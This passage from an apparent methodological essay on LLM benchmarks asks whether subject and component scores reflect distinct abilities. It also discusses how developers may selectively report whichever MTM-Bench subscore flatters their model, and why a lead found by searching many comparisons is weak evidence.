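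Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the main patterns of right and wrong answers, hardly more than the 3.1% in the simulations. By this measure, a model that did well on one chemistry question was not especially likely to do well on other chemistry questions. But the models' rankings differed between subjects more than they would if the subjects tested a single ability, with a median correlation of 0.43 instead of 0.68. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the subject scores don't justify claims about distinct abilities, although small differences may exist. Their most sensitive method would have detected two abilities correlated at 0.8 about 79% of the time, but would usually have missed abilities correlated at 0.9.

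Subject scores can look even more alike when more models are included. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a median correlation of 0.916 between 56 subjects on the general-knowledge test MMLU, across 4,272 models. About 98% of these models were community-made variants, mostly of a fairly small set of base models, so the sample is much less varied than its size suggests.

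Xie and colleagues use the overlap to improve the subject scores by estimating a model's ability in each subject partly from its results in the others. This helps most in subjects with few questions, such as college physics, which has 91. Sinharay and colleagues recommend a similar weighted average for exams. For a candidate who scores 12 out of 30 in mathematics and has a nearly average total, it gives an estimated mathematics score of 14.4. The same approach would make the component scores in MTM-Bench less noisy, but it would also pull unusual profiles towards the average, and those profiles are the main reason for keeping the scores separate.

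These subject scores come from different questions, while MTM-Bench scores the same answer separately for meaning, language and format. High correlations between subjects therefore don't imply that these three are one skill.

### Choosing the flattering score

Separate scores also give developers more results to choose from. MTM-Bench reports eight averages for each model, and five models come first on at least one of them.

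| Measure | Best model |
|---|---|
| Joint success | Qwen3-Max |
| Meaning | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Language | Qwen3.5-Plus |
| Format | Qwen3.5-Plus |
| Least contamination | GPT-5.4 |
| Semantic reversal | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Final-state extraction | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Language purity | Qwen3-Max |

Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek could each truthfully advertise a first place. Dividing the three scores by three task families and three response languages offers even more choice, with 27 comparisons between any two models. If the models were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. Real comparisons overlap, so this figure is only a guide, but a lead found by searching through 27 results is much weaker evidence than a lead on a measure named in advance.

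Most benchmarks offer this kind of choice. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 363 entries report subscores and 91 do not. *GardenBench* (2026) describes how developers can report only the benchmarks on which their models do well. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) found that the apparent winner on a chemistry benchmark depended on whether readers saw the mean or the median.

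Developers can select favourable scores without meaning to mislead. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. It found that most models' published scores were above their median score across a range of prompts. A developer may have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

Selective reporting may distort comparisons between leading models, but how much is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers had reported and once from benchmarks they had not. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for particular benchmarks or reporting scores strategically. But it counted a benchmark as reported if any leading developer had ever published a result on it, so it could miss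 a developer that left out its own bad result on a popular test.

Gilda and Gilda accept that a mean score can help people find good models but deny that it justifies a claim of general superiority. The same caution applies when a model ranks first on one component. A company that needs Chinese summaries could decide before testing to judge models by joint success on Chinese responses. If a model then led on format instead, the company could test that lead on new questions before relying on it.
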